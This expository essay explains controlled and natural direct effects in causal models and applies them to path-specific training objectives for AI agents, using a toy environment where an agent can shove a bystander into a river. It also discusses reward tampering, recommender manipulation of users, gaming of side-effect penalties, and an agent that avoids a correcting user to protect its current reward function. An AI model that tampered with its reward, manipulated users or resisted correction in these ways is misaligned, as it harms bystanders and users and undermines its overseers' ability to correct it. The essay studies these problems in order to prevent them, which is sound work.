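# Controlled and natural direct effects in path-specific training objectives, and the counterfactual test of intention

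## Causal models, mediators and the problem of harm used as a means

In reinforcement learning, a designer attaches numerical rewards to events, and an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total, called the return. A path-specific objective credits an action only with the effects that reach the return along causal paths the designer permits. It ignores effects that pass through one designated variable, such as a user's political opinions or an injury to a bystander, so the agent may still affect that variable but gains nothing by doing so.

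*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) sets out the general method and shows that it covers several earlier proposals. One of these, from the post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. Under this proposal, an AI system would maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code of the program that computes the reward, so it would gain nothing by rewriting that program.

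The return usually depends on the variable being ignored, so the designer still has to give that variable a value to calculate the return. The designer can use a constant or the value the variable would have taken under a default course of action, called the baseline policy. In causal statistics, the first choice corresponds to the controlled direct effect and the second to the natural direct effect. The two choices can lead to different behaviour.

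Moral philosophers have long made a distinction close to the one these designers want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits someone pursuing a good end to cause a death as a side effect, but forbids killing an innocent person as a means to that end. A path-specific objective removes the benefit of harm as a means, but harm as a side effect has to be handled in some other way.

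### The barging environment

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy environment. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round takes so long that the ice cream melts first, and the agent earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river, and the agent can barge the person into the water. The payoffs depend on where the person is:

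| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way (L) | Reward 1; episode ends | Reward 1; episode ends |
| Short way (S) | Nothing happens | Reward 10; episode ends |
| Barge (B) | Person goes into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The person starts on the path. If the agent goes the long way, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it tries the short way, it gets nowhere. If it barges, it gets no reward on that step, but the person is now in the river and the short way gives a reward of 10. An ordinary reward maximiser therefore plays B and then S, for a total of 10 rather than 1. The long way would be better only if the agent discounted a reward one step away by more than 90 per cent.

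The agent gets no reward for the push itself. The push is valuable only because it moves the person from one column of the table to the other, and in that sense the agent uses the person's position as a means. Leaving the person out of the reward function would not remove the motive to push, since no entry in the table rewards getting a bystander wet in itself. The motive arises because the person's position determines the value of the short way.

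In a case this simple, the designer could penalise barging. Farquhar and colleagues consider a penalty of 11, which lowers the total for barging to −1 and makes the long way the better choice. (Any penalty above 9 would be enough.) They use the penalised return only as an "oracle", a benchmark that designers of real systems would not have.

### The example as a causal model

A structural causal model turns a story like this into equations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has endogenous variables, each with a deterministic function that computes it from other variables, and exogenous variables, which represent whatever the model leaves unexplained. All the randomness is in the exogenous variables, so fixing their values determines every other variable.

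For the barging example it is easiest to collapse the episode into one choice. Let the action A be one of three plans: *long*, *short*, or *barge*, which means pushing the person and then taking the short way. Let Z be the person's position when the agent sets off for the ice cream, either *path* or *river*, and let U be the return. The person might also fall in unaided, a possibility that Farquhar and colleagues mention without giving it a probability; 5 per cent will do for the arithmetic. An exogenous variable ε equals 1 if the person slips and 0 if not. The functions are then:

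- Z = river if A = barge or ε = 1; otherwise Z = path.
- U = 1 if A = long; U = 10 if A is short or barge and Z = river; otherwise U = 0.

The action affects the return directly, because the long way and the short way have different rewards, and also through Z. Z is therefore a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Averaging over ε gives an expected return of 1 for the long way, 0.5 for the short way (a 5 per cent chance of 10) and 10 for barging.

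An **intervention** on a variable, written do(Z = z), replaces its function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Suppose the agent barges, and the intervention is do(Z = path). The function for Z would have returned *river*, but the intervention sets Z to *path*, so the function for U receives A = barge and Z = path. The result is U_{barge,path} = 0. In this hypothetical world, the agent shoves the person but the person stays on the path, so the short way remains closed.

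A variable's **potential response** to an intervention is the value it would take under that intervention. For example, Z_long is the person's position if the agent goes the long way. Z_long is *path* when ε = 0 and *river* when ε = 1, because in the second case the person slips regardless of what the agent does. A potential response can therefore vary with chance.

In a **nested counterfactual**, the value imposed on one variable is itself a potential response. For example, U_{barge,Z_long} is the return from barging if the person were wherever they would have been had the agent gone the long way. To calculate it, we first find Z_long, then find the return for A = barge with Z set to that value. With ε = 0, Z_long is *path* and the return is 0. With ε = 1, Z_long is *river* and the return is 10. The value of ε must be the same in both steps, so a person who slips in one also slips in the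 other. The general form is U_{a,Z_ā}, where a is the action under consideration and ā is the baseline action.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system shows a user posts, which influence the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine the clicks. Their nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the default posts would get if the user held the opinions that some other post d would have produced. The effect of d reaches the clicks only through opinion, whereas in U_{barge,Z_long} the effect of barging reaches the return by every route except the person's position.

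Nested counterfactuals also give a precise version of "used as a means". In Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the expected return of every optimal policy would change when the variable is set to the value it would have had under some other decision. In the barging model, the only optimal plan is to barge, with an expected return of 10. If Z had the value it would have had under the long way, the expected return of barging would be 0.5, so the agent has an incentive to control the person's position. Suppose the push also made a splash that affected no reward. Every optimal plan would cause the splash, but removing it would leave the return at 10, so the agent would have no incentive to control it, and the splash would be a side effect rather than a means.

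The diagram of arrows between the variables is often enough to rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when some chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the return. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a related result, that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if there is such a chain through it. Cutting every such chain is attractive to a designer because it removes the incentive regardless of the model's numerical values.

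### Removing the motive or pricing the harm

Designers usually try to remedy bad behaviour by amending the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that designers tend to do this by hand, one unwanted behaviour at a time, which is tedious and does not address harms that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues also worry that, for some variables, a designer could not write a good reward even if they knew about the harm.

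*Delicate state* is a variable that is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do damage. A variable may be subtle because there is no defensible ranking of its values, as with a user's political views, or because the designers cannot be trusted to write the ranking down. A good rule may also be impossible to enforce. If the variable is the physical machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for altering it. Other rewards may be illegal, since rewarding an agent for where it moves the market price of an asset may amount to market manipulation. Designers also sometimes want a division of labour, just as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and disregard the political consequences.

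User preferences are the standard example. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case a recommender rewarded for clicks gains by making users more emotional. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) likewise describes how a language model that learns a person's tastes could, over many conversations, shift those tastes in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them. To quantify this harm, a designer would need to assign a value to each preference a person might come to hold.

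Everitt and colleagues propose instead to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Good recommendations still increase the reward, but changing the user's opinions does not, so the designer never has to decide which opinions are desirable. However, the model has to predict what the *original* user would click on. If its training data already reflect the influence of earlier posts, part of the incentive to change the user's opinions returns.

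Removing an agent's motive to influence a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues take to mean that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Their analogy is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be stable in this way, since most people hold them under pressure from many directions, but this is a conjecture, and Farquhar and colleagues say that proving a system stable is an open problem. In the barging world, if the path were so narrow that people fell in whenever the agent hurried past, the person's position would not be stable, and an agent with no interest in that position would still be dangerous.

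### Not using, not changing and keeping constant

An instruction to leave the person alone can mean three easily confused things: the agent should not *use* the person's position, should not *change* it, or should *keep it constant*. Researchers have pursued the last two in other AI safety work, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the world departs from some reference state.

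Keeping things constant is the most intrusive of these. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) puts an agent in a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When penalized for departing from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because a customer who eats the sushi changes the world irreversibly. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that in environments where new patterns keep appearing on a grid, a similar penalty led agents to destroy the new patterns, which brought the grid closer to its initial configuration. In the barging example, a rule of keeping Z constant would give the agent a reason to stop a stumbling person from falling in. Most people would welcome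 that, but in the restaurant the same rule gives the agent a reason to keep the customer from eating.

For an agent told not to *change* the variable, the reference point is instead the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But the penalty can still lead to unwanted behavior. When Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

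Both penalties make the return depend on the variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that if a policy affects a variable and the designer adds a penalty for that effect, the agent therefore acquires an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because it now gains by holding it near the reference value. An agent that merely does not *use* the variable has no such incentive and lets it drift, whether from the agent's own side effects or for unrelated reasons. Carey thinks the choice depends on what the designer is worried about. A designer who fears that a recommender will manipulate its users should remove the motive and let people's tastes develop. A designer who fears that other people's content will draw users into extremism may want the system to resist the drift, and then a penalty is the better tool.

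A designer who has decided not to use the variable still has to choose what to put in its place. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, which may alter how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. Pearl observes that eliminating the headaches the drug causes is different from setting all headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

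The barging model has the same ambiguity. If Z is fixed at *path*, barging returns 0 whether or not the person would have slipped. If Z is fixed at Z_long, barging returns 0 on a day when the person keeps their footing and 10 on a day when they fall in unaided. A common test of whether someone intended a harm is to ask whether they would still have acted if the harm had not occurred. Here, "had not occurred" could mean that nobody ends up in the river, or only that nobody ends up there because of the agent. Which value should Z take, and does either capture what people mean when they say that the agent would still have acted without the harm?

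## Controlled and natural direct effects defined

Epidemiologists ran into this ambiguity well before AI researchers did. They wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect does not pass through some intermediate variable. The natural question is whether the outcome would differ if the treatment changed and the intermediate variable "remained unchanged". In a history of the field, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015) explain the competing definitions of a direct effect as different readings of that phrase. The phrase can mean that someone sets the variable to a chosen value, or that the variable takes the value it would have had without the treatment.

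### The two definitions

The **controlled direct effect** of an action a, relative to a baseline action ā, follows the first reading:

CDE_z(a, ā) = E[U_{a,z} − U_{ā,z}]

Both terms contain the same constant z, so only the action differs. E averages over the exogenous variables, which in the barging model means averaging over whether the person slips. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that there is a separate controlled direct effect for every value of z. The controlled direct effect of barging compared with taking the long way is 0 − 1 = −1 if the person stays on the path, and 10 − 1 = 9 if the person is in the river.

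The **natural direct effect** follows the second reading:

NDE(a, ā) = E[U_{a,Z_ā} − U_ā]

The first term is a nested counterfactual, in which the agent does a but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under ā. The second term is the ordinary return from the baseline action, where the mediator has that value anyway. Here too, Z has the same value in both terms, but that value comes from the model and can vary from case to case. For barging, the difference is −1 on the 95 days out of 100 when the person keeps their footing and 9 on the five days when they slip. The average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 9 = −0.5.

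*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) shows the same thing in an invented example with people instead of days. Eight school students may attend a college preparation programme, which affects their readiness for college partly by making them more self-aware. Without the programme, Bo would have low self-awareness, Sam medium and Kat high. A controlled direct effect is calculated with all eight students at the same level of self-awareness, and the natural direct effect with each student at the level they would have without the programme. For the natural effect, Bo therefore attends the programme with self-awareness still low, and Bo's readiness rises from 4 to 7 instead of to 9.

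The controlled effect dates from 1986, when the epidemiologist James Robins considered two treatments given in succession and compared patients' outcomes with and without the first when everyone receives the second. Robins and Greenland introduced the natural effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). They called it the "pure" direct effect and warned that randomising the treatment alone is not enough to measure it. Pearl adopted their definition in 2001 and renamed it "natural".

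Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the purpose of the 1992 definition with a trial that gets smokers to quit. Quitting reduces both heart attacks and high blood pressure, which itself causes heart attacks. The definition is meant to measure how much of the reduction in heart attacks would remain if quitting did not affect blood pressure. A controlled effect does not measure this, because it gives everyone the same blood pressure status, whereas some smokers would have developed high blood pressure and others would not.

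Robins also proposed a third reading of "remained unchanged", which considers only the cases where the mediator would have had the same value under either action. In the barging model these are the days when the person falls in anyway. The effect on those days is 9, but it is undefined on the other 95 per cent of days, when the push moves the person. This reading is therefore of little use to a designer who needs to score the push.

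### Prescriptive and descriptive effects

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. In a prescriptive question, the mediator is held at a level that suits some policy. For example, a health service might want to predict how much a drug would help if every patient also took a fixed dose of aspirin. It does not need to know how much aspirin patients take on their own. A descriptive question is about attribution, such as whether treated patients recover more often because of the treatment itself or because they take more aspirin. Answering it requires knowing how much aspirin each patient would have taken without the treatment.

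The two effects can differ even for a single person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and whom the treatment helps only when aspirin is present. Suppose the patient never recovers untreated, and count recovery as 1 and non-recovery as 0. To find the natural effect, we keep aspirin at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is zero. The patient then doesn't recover with or without the treatment, so the effect is 0 − 0 = 0. To find the controlled effect at a nonzero dose, we give the aspirin in both cases. The patient recovers only with the treatment, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. (At a dose of zero, the controlled effect is also 0.) A doctor who can prescribe aspirin along with the treatment would want the controlled effect at a nonzero dose. The natural effect of 0 means that the treatment does nothing for this patient unless it also changes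 how much aspirin they take.

Pearl gives no figures for his example of a manufacturer who wants to reformulate a drug so that it no longer causes headaches. Suppose the drug gives every patient a headache, 10 per cent of patients would have had one without it, and everyone with a headache takes aspirin. Suppose also that the drug has a 60 per cent chance of curing a patient who takes aspirin and a 40 per cent chance of curing one who doesn't, whether or not the patient is prone to headaches, and that nobody recovers without the drug.

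The existing drug cures 60 per cent of patients, since they all end up taking aspirin. After the reformulation, only the 10 per cent who get headaches for other reasons still take aspirin, so the natural direct effect is a cure rate of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 per cent. The controlled direct effect with every headache set to zero is 40 per cent, because then the 10 per cent would not take aspirin either.

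The gap is small with these figures, but the two operations differ in kind. Pearl observes that the usual do(Z = z) notation cannot express the reformulation, because the reformulation does not fix any variable. It switches off the arrow from the drug to the headache and leaves the other causes of headaches alone. Similarly, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor did not react to it, rather than what it would achieve if the competitor's behaviour were fixed at some level.

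A US appeals court also used a test of the descriptive form in a 1996 employment discrimination case. It asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl treats the natural direct effect as a literal translation of this test, because it changes the employee's race while keeping their qualifications as they are, and doesn't require a standard level of qualification for all applicants.

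### Pure and total direct effects

So far the natural effect has kept Z at its value under the baseline action. It is equally possible to keep Z at its value under a, in both terms:

E[U_a − U_{ā,Z_a}]

Robins and Greenland call the effect with Z at Z_ā the **pure direct effect** and the effect with Z at Z_a the **total direct effect**. Unless otherwise stated, "natural direct effect" means the pure one. Carey's "subtractive" definition of intent corresponds to the pure form and the "additive" definition to the total form.

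To see how they can differ, it helps to split the action in two. Nguyen and colleagues suggest imagining a treatment as a pair of switches, one of which acts only on the mediator while the other does everything else. Barging splits this way easily, into a push and a choice of route. The pure direct effect is the result of changing the route with the push switched off. The total direct effect is the result of changing the route with the push switched on. The table gives the average return for each combination:

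| Route | Person where the long way would leave them (Z_long) | Person where barging would leave them (Z_barge) | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 0 (pure) |
| Short way, as in barging | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 (total) |
| Direct effect | −0.5 (pure) | 9 (total) | |

The pure and total direct effects compare the same two routes. The pure direct effect is slightly negative because the short way is usually closed without the push. Once the person is in the river, the short way is much better, so the total direct effect is large and positive.

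The last column shows the **natural indirect effect**, in which the route stays fixed and only the mediator changes. Pearl defines it as

NIE(a, ā) = E[U_{ā,Z_a}] − E[U_ā]

For barging it is 0, since an agent on the long way gets 1 wherever the person is. The total effect of barging, TE(a, ā) = E[U_a] − E[U_ā], is 10 − 1 = 9. One can get from the top left of the table to the bottom right by two routes. Going down and then across gives −0.5 + 9.5, and going across and then down gives 0 + 9. Pearl's Theorem 3 states this in general:

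TE(a, ā) = NDE(a, ā) − NIE(ā, a)

TE(a, ā) = NIE(a, ā) − NDE(ā, a)

Swapping the arguments makes a the baseline, so the effect measures the change in the opposite direction and takes a minus sign. In the first line, NIE(ā, a) = 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 is the change from barging with the person in the river to barging with the person wherever they would otherwise have been. The first line therefore gives −0.5 − (−9.5) = 9. In the second line, NDE(ā, a) = 1 − 10 = −9, and the total direct effect is this natural effect with its sign reversed.

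Adding the pure direct effect to the pure indirect effect gives −0.5 instead of 9. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a starker example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither is any use without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. Nguyen and colleagues think the problem lies in the original question, which assumes that the two paths contribute separately, and they do not regard the existence of two answers as a weakness of the definitions.

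They suggest that researchers use the pure direct effect if they take the direct effect for granted and want to know whether the mediator adds anything, and the total direct effect if they take the mediator's role for granted and want to know whether anything else is going on. A designer who wants to stop an agent gaining from a push has a more practical reason to choose the pure form, which removes the push's value. If Z instead stays at Z_a, the first term of the direct effect is U_a, the return the agent actually gets, and the push retains all its value.

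### The natural effect as an average of controlled effects

The natural effect of −0.5 came from averaging −1 and 9, which are the two controlled effects of barging. The weights, 0.95 and 0.05, are the probabilities that the person would be on the path or in the river if the agent went the long way. Pearl gives the general formula:

NDE(a, ā) = Σ_z [E(U | a, z) − E(U | ā, z)] P(z | ā)

The bracket is the controlled effect at z, expressed in observable averages, and P(z | ā) is how often z occurs under the baseline action. The formula does not hold in every causal model, and the derivation shows what it requires. The first step is to sort the cases by the value the mediator would have had under the baseline:

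E[U_{a,Z_ā}] = Σ_z E[U_{a,z} | Z_ā = z] P(Z_ā = z)

This is true in any model. To turn it into an average of controlled effects, we have to drop the condition Z_ā = z from the expectation, which is valid if U_{a,z} is independent of Z_ā. That means knowing the mediator's value under the baseline would not help predict how well a turns out with Z set to z. This is usually called cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to worlds where the agent acts differently.

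The second requirement is no confounding, so that observed averages can replace the results of interventions. Pearl shows that cross-world independence holds in Markovian models, where the causal diagram has no loops and the exogenous variables are mutually independent. If, in addition, nothing confounds the effect of the action on the mediator, the formula above follows. More generally, a set of background variables may account for the dependence between U_{a,z} and Z_ā. The average must then be taken within each combination of their values before the results are combined.

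The barging model satisfies cross-world independence, because a slip affects the return only by changing the person's position. The bracket still has to be calculated from the model's equations, since no one ever observes a barge that leaves the person on the path. The independence fails if rain both makes people slip and turns the short way to mud, so that the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. With Z at its natural value, the short way is closed on dry days because the person stays on the path, and it is worthless on wet days, when the person falls in, because of the mud. Barging therefore returns 0 every day, and the natural effect is −1.

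Averaging the controlled effects gives a different result. With the person in the river every day, barging returns 10 on the 95 per cent of days that are dry, so the controlled effect is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. With the person on the path it is −1, as before. The weighted average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 8.5 = −0.525, roughly half the true figure. The average is wrong because it includes, for the wet days, the gain from a short cut that is open only in dry weather.

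Robins and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure, in two imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Patients in a trial have access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. Patients outside the trial have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to take the drug. People who are more inclined to accept medical treatment are more likely to take ivermectin outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it. So whether a patient would take ivermectin outside the trial helps predict how well they would do inside it, which violates cross-world independence. The available data determine the controlled effect of having the clinic, both with ivermectin and without it, but not the natural effect.

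### When the effects agree

If the difference in return between a and ā is the same at every value of the mediator, the controlled, pure and total direct effects are all equal. Statisticians say in this case that there is no interaction between the action and the mediator. Suppose having the person in the river added 10 to the return on either route. The return from barging would then be 1 lower than the return from the long way wherever the person was, and every version of the direct effect would be −1.

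In the standard case, a linear model with expected return θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂Z, the controlled and natural direct effects both equal θ₁ (Ding 2023, *A First Course in Causal Inference*). According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, this is why the distinction never came up in the earlier literature on linear models. It appears once the model includes an interaction term, θ₃AZ. The controlled effect is then θ₁ + θ₃z, and the natural effect, under the assumptions behind the averaging formula, is θ₁ + θ₃E(Z_ā).

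The barging model can be written this way, with A = 0 for the long way and 1 for barging, and Z = 0 for the path and 1 for the river. The coefficients are θ₁ = −1 and θ₃ = 10, so the direct effect is −1 + 10z. The controlled effect is therefore −1 at z = 0 and 9 at z = 1. Z averages 0.05 under the long way, so the natural effect is −0.5. Holding Z constant would reproduce that figure only at z = 0.05, which is impossible because Z can only be 0 or 1. A continuous mediator, such as a dose or a price, can be held at its baseline average. In a linear model with an interaction, this gives the right average effect, though it will generally be wrong for individual cases.

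*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes a four-way decomposition by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that can be used to calculate the size of the disagreement. The total effect is the sum of a controlled direct effect, a reference interaction, a mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. For barging, with the path as the reference value, these are −1, 0.5, 9.5 and 0. The reference interaction is the gap between the controlled and natural direct effects, and equals the interaction coefficient, 10, times the 5 per cent chance that the person ends up in the river under the baseline. The mediated interaction is the gap between the pure and total direct effects, and equals 10 times the 95-point increase in that chance when the agent barges.

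The controlled and pure direct effects agree if the constant equals Z_ā in every case, even where there is an interaction. If the person never slipped, Z_long would always be *path*, and both effects would be −1, though the total direct effect would still be 9. If the person slips with probability p, the pure direct effect is −1 + 10p, but the controlled direct effect at *path* is still −1.

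## How a path-specific objective replaces the designated variable

A direct effect compares one action with one baseline. But to train an agent, a designer needs a score for every action it might take, so that the learning algorithm can search for the highest-scoring one. Farquhar and colleagues build this score from Pearl's path-specific effect, which extends the natural direct effect to any chosen set of causal paths.

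### Scoring an action

The designer starts with the causal diagram and deletes arrows until no chain leads from the action to the designated variable Z. In the barging model, the designer only has to delete the arrow from the action to the person's position. In an environment with many time steps, the state at each step consists of Z and everything else, S. The designer then deletes the arrows into Z from both the actions and S, because an action could otherwise affect Z through S. The arrows out of Z stay, so the return still depends on where the person is.

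The designer also needs a baseline action ā and a policy π for the agent's later steps. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing π leaves only the present action to choose, so the single-decision definitions apply.

To score an action a, the designer works through the altered model one variable at a time. A variable receives the value its cause takes when the agent does a if the arrow from that cause remains, or the value the cause would have had under ā if the arrow was deleted. In the barging model, the function for Z therefore always receives *long*, while the function for U receives the plan being scored.

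In Definition 5.1 of the paper, the path-specific objective is the effect of a relative to ā in this altered model. By Proposition 1, this effect equals U_{a,Z_ā}, with later steps following π, minus the return from the baseline action. That return is the same for every a, so subtracting it cannot change which action scores highest.

The table shows the average score of each plan in the barging model, first with the ordinary return and then with three different replacements for Z:

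| Plan | Ordinary return | Z set to *path* | Z set to Z_long | Z set to *river* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Barge | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |

Subtracting the baseline's return of 1 from the Z_long column gives the natural direct effects: 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting 1 from the *path* column gives the controlled direct effects: 0, −1 and −1. The long way has the highest value in both columns, with or without the subtraction, so maximising a direct effect is the same as maximising the return with Z replaced.

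When the agent chooses one move at a time, the score of a move depends on the agent's policy for later steps. Suppose that after the first move, the agent takes the short way if the person is in the river and the long way otherwise. To score an initial push, the designer sets the person's position to *path* at every later step. The agent's later moves depend on this replaced position, so it takes the long way and earns 1, one step late. Setting off on the long way immediately earns the same reward without the delay, so it scores higher if later rewards are discounted at all. Without discounting, the two options tie, because the objective removes the reward for pushing but adds no penalty for it.

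### Why either value removes the incentive

In symbols, an instrumental control incentive on Z means that, for every optimal action a* and some alternative d,

E[U_{a*,Z_d}] ≠ E[U_{a*}]

where both averages are conditional on whatever the agent observes before acting.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version of this definition to replace one that was too broad. Under the older definition, an agent had an incentive on any variable it would benefit from setting at will. A chess program therefore always had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Using Z_d restricts the definition to values that the agent's own decisions could produce.

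The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, with the optimal action as the baseline. For barging, this effect is the −9.5 calculated earlier, so the incentive is present. With the long way as the baseline, the indirect effect is 0, and an analyst who looked only at that figure would miss the incentive to push.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision through Z to the return. If no chain leads from the decision to Z, then Z has the same value under every decision, so replacing it with Z_d changes nothing. If no chain leads from Z to the return, Z may change but the return does not. Conversely, wherever the full chain exists, they can construct a model with the incentive by having each variable on the chain copy the one before it.

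The same argument shows that a constant and Z_ā both remove the incentive:

1. Take any alternative action d and hold the exogenous variables fixed, so that it is settled whether the person slips.
2. In the training model, the value of Z is either the constant z or the value that Z's function returns for ā. Neither depends on d.
3. The value Z would have under d is therefore the value it already has, and substituting it leaves the return unchanged.
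4. This holds whether or not the person slips, so it also holds on average. The two sides of the definition are equal, and there is no incentive.

The proof holds for any constant the designer picks and any baseline, sensible or not. In the last column of the table, Z is always *river*. An agent trained on those scores has no incentive to control the person's position, because barging scores the same as the short way. But since the scores are equal, the agent may still push the person in. Proving that a replacement removes the incentive is therefore not enough to decide which replacement to use.

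The requirement in step 2 is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the substituted value must not depend on the action, even indirectly. If the designer took the person's position from a camera image recorded just after the agent moved, the push would determine the substituted position and regain its full value of 10.

Carey and colleagues raise the problem that another variable can also serve as a proxy for Z. Suppose the barging model had a separate variable for whether the path is clear, with its own arrow from the action, and the return depended on this variable. The designer could freeze the person's position and prove that no incentive remained on it, yet the agent would still gain by clearing the path.

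### Policy baseline, state baseline and fixed state

Definition 5.1 specifies the natural value. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to supply it in practice. They describe two of these as heuristics, one of which is a constant.

With a **policy baseline**, the designer chooses a trusted policy, simulates how Z would evolve under it from the current state, and replaces Z with the result. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the most principled of the three options, but it requires a simulator good enough to predict what would have happened.

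This is a natural value, except that Farquhar and colleagues write the replacement as a draw from the distribution of Z under the baseline, whereas Z_ā uses the same exogenous values as the action being scored. The two can give different scores, as in the earlier example where rain both makes the person slip and turns the short way to mud. Barging scores 0 with Z_ā, as before, but 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.475 with a separate draw, because the draw sometimes puts the person in the river on a dry day. A separate draw is sure to give the right average only under cross-world independence.

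A **state baseline** is a rule for how Z tends to change given the previous state, regardless of the agent's action. For example, someone standing on this path might slip 5 per cent of the time. If the rule comes from averaging over the actions of a baseline policy, it is another way to get the natural distribution. A designer can also write the rule without a policy in mind, which makes the replacement closer to a controlled value drawn at random, since it need not match what would happen under any particular baseline policy.

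With a **fixed state**, the designer uses the present value of Z at every later step. This value doesn't depend on the action being scored, so the comparison gives a controlled direct effect. It is also the natural value whenever the baseline would leave Z unchanged. In the barging model, the fixed state is *path*, which matches Z_long on the 95 days out of 100 when the person keeps their footing.

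The designer resets the constant to the present value of Z at each new decision, so if the person falls in, the next decision uses *river* and the agent takes the short way. A fixed state therefore accounts for a change in Z only after it happens, whereas a policy baseline also accounts for changes that may come. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the fixed state when the designer can record the present value and expects it to change little, which is also when the controlled and natural values are closest.

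### Earlier proposals on the same scale

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three options with an agent told to maximise a reward described on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the reward depends on a fixed state that the agent cannot change. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour (Z_a), the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on (Z_ā), the agent can still write a note, but the note does not affect the reward.

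Most of the earlier proposals fit somewhere on this scale:

| Proposal | Designated variable | Value put in its place | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward-function optimisation | Reward function | Its present version | Controlled (fixed state) |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | The original preferences | Controlled (fixed state) |
| Counterfactual reward | Reward function | The version a safe policy would have led to | Natural |
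| Inert posts | User's opinions | Opinions after posts that change nobody's mind | Natural |
| Taylor's rule | Any chosen channel | A draw under the agent's own policy | Natural, with the agent as its own baseline |
| Decoupled approval | Mechanism that produces the reward | A separate draw under the agent's own policy | Natural, with the agent as its own baseline |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small gridworld where the two proposals about reward functions are easiest to compare. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Passing a square with a user on it corrects the mistake. The agent can also visit two squares that switch the rewards directly. An ordinary reward maximiser uses them to make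 both objects earn reward, then collects both.

Under current reward-function optimisation, an idea traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-modifying programs, the agent evaluates future states with its present reward function. This alone doesn't ensure that the agent accepts correction. If it takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, it has a reason to protect the present one, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The future reward function still affects the outcomes the agent values now, through the agent's own later actions. To remove this effect from its planning, the agent must plan as though its later actions would also follow the present function. It then doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

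A counterfactual-reward agent uses the reward function that a safe policy would have produced. In this example, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds from the start. At the first step, the fixed value is therefore *rocks* and the natural value is *diamonds*. The agent with the fixed value gets the right goal only because its route takes it past the user.

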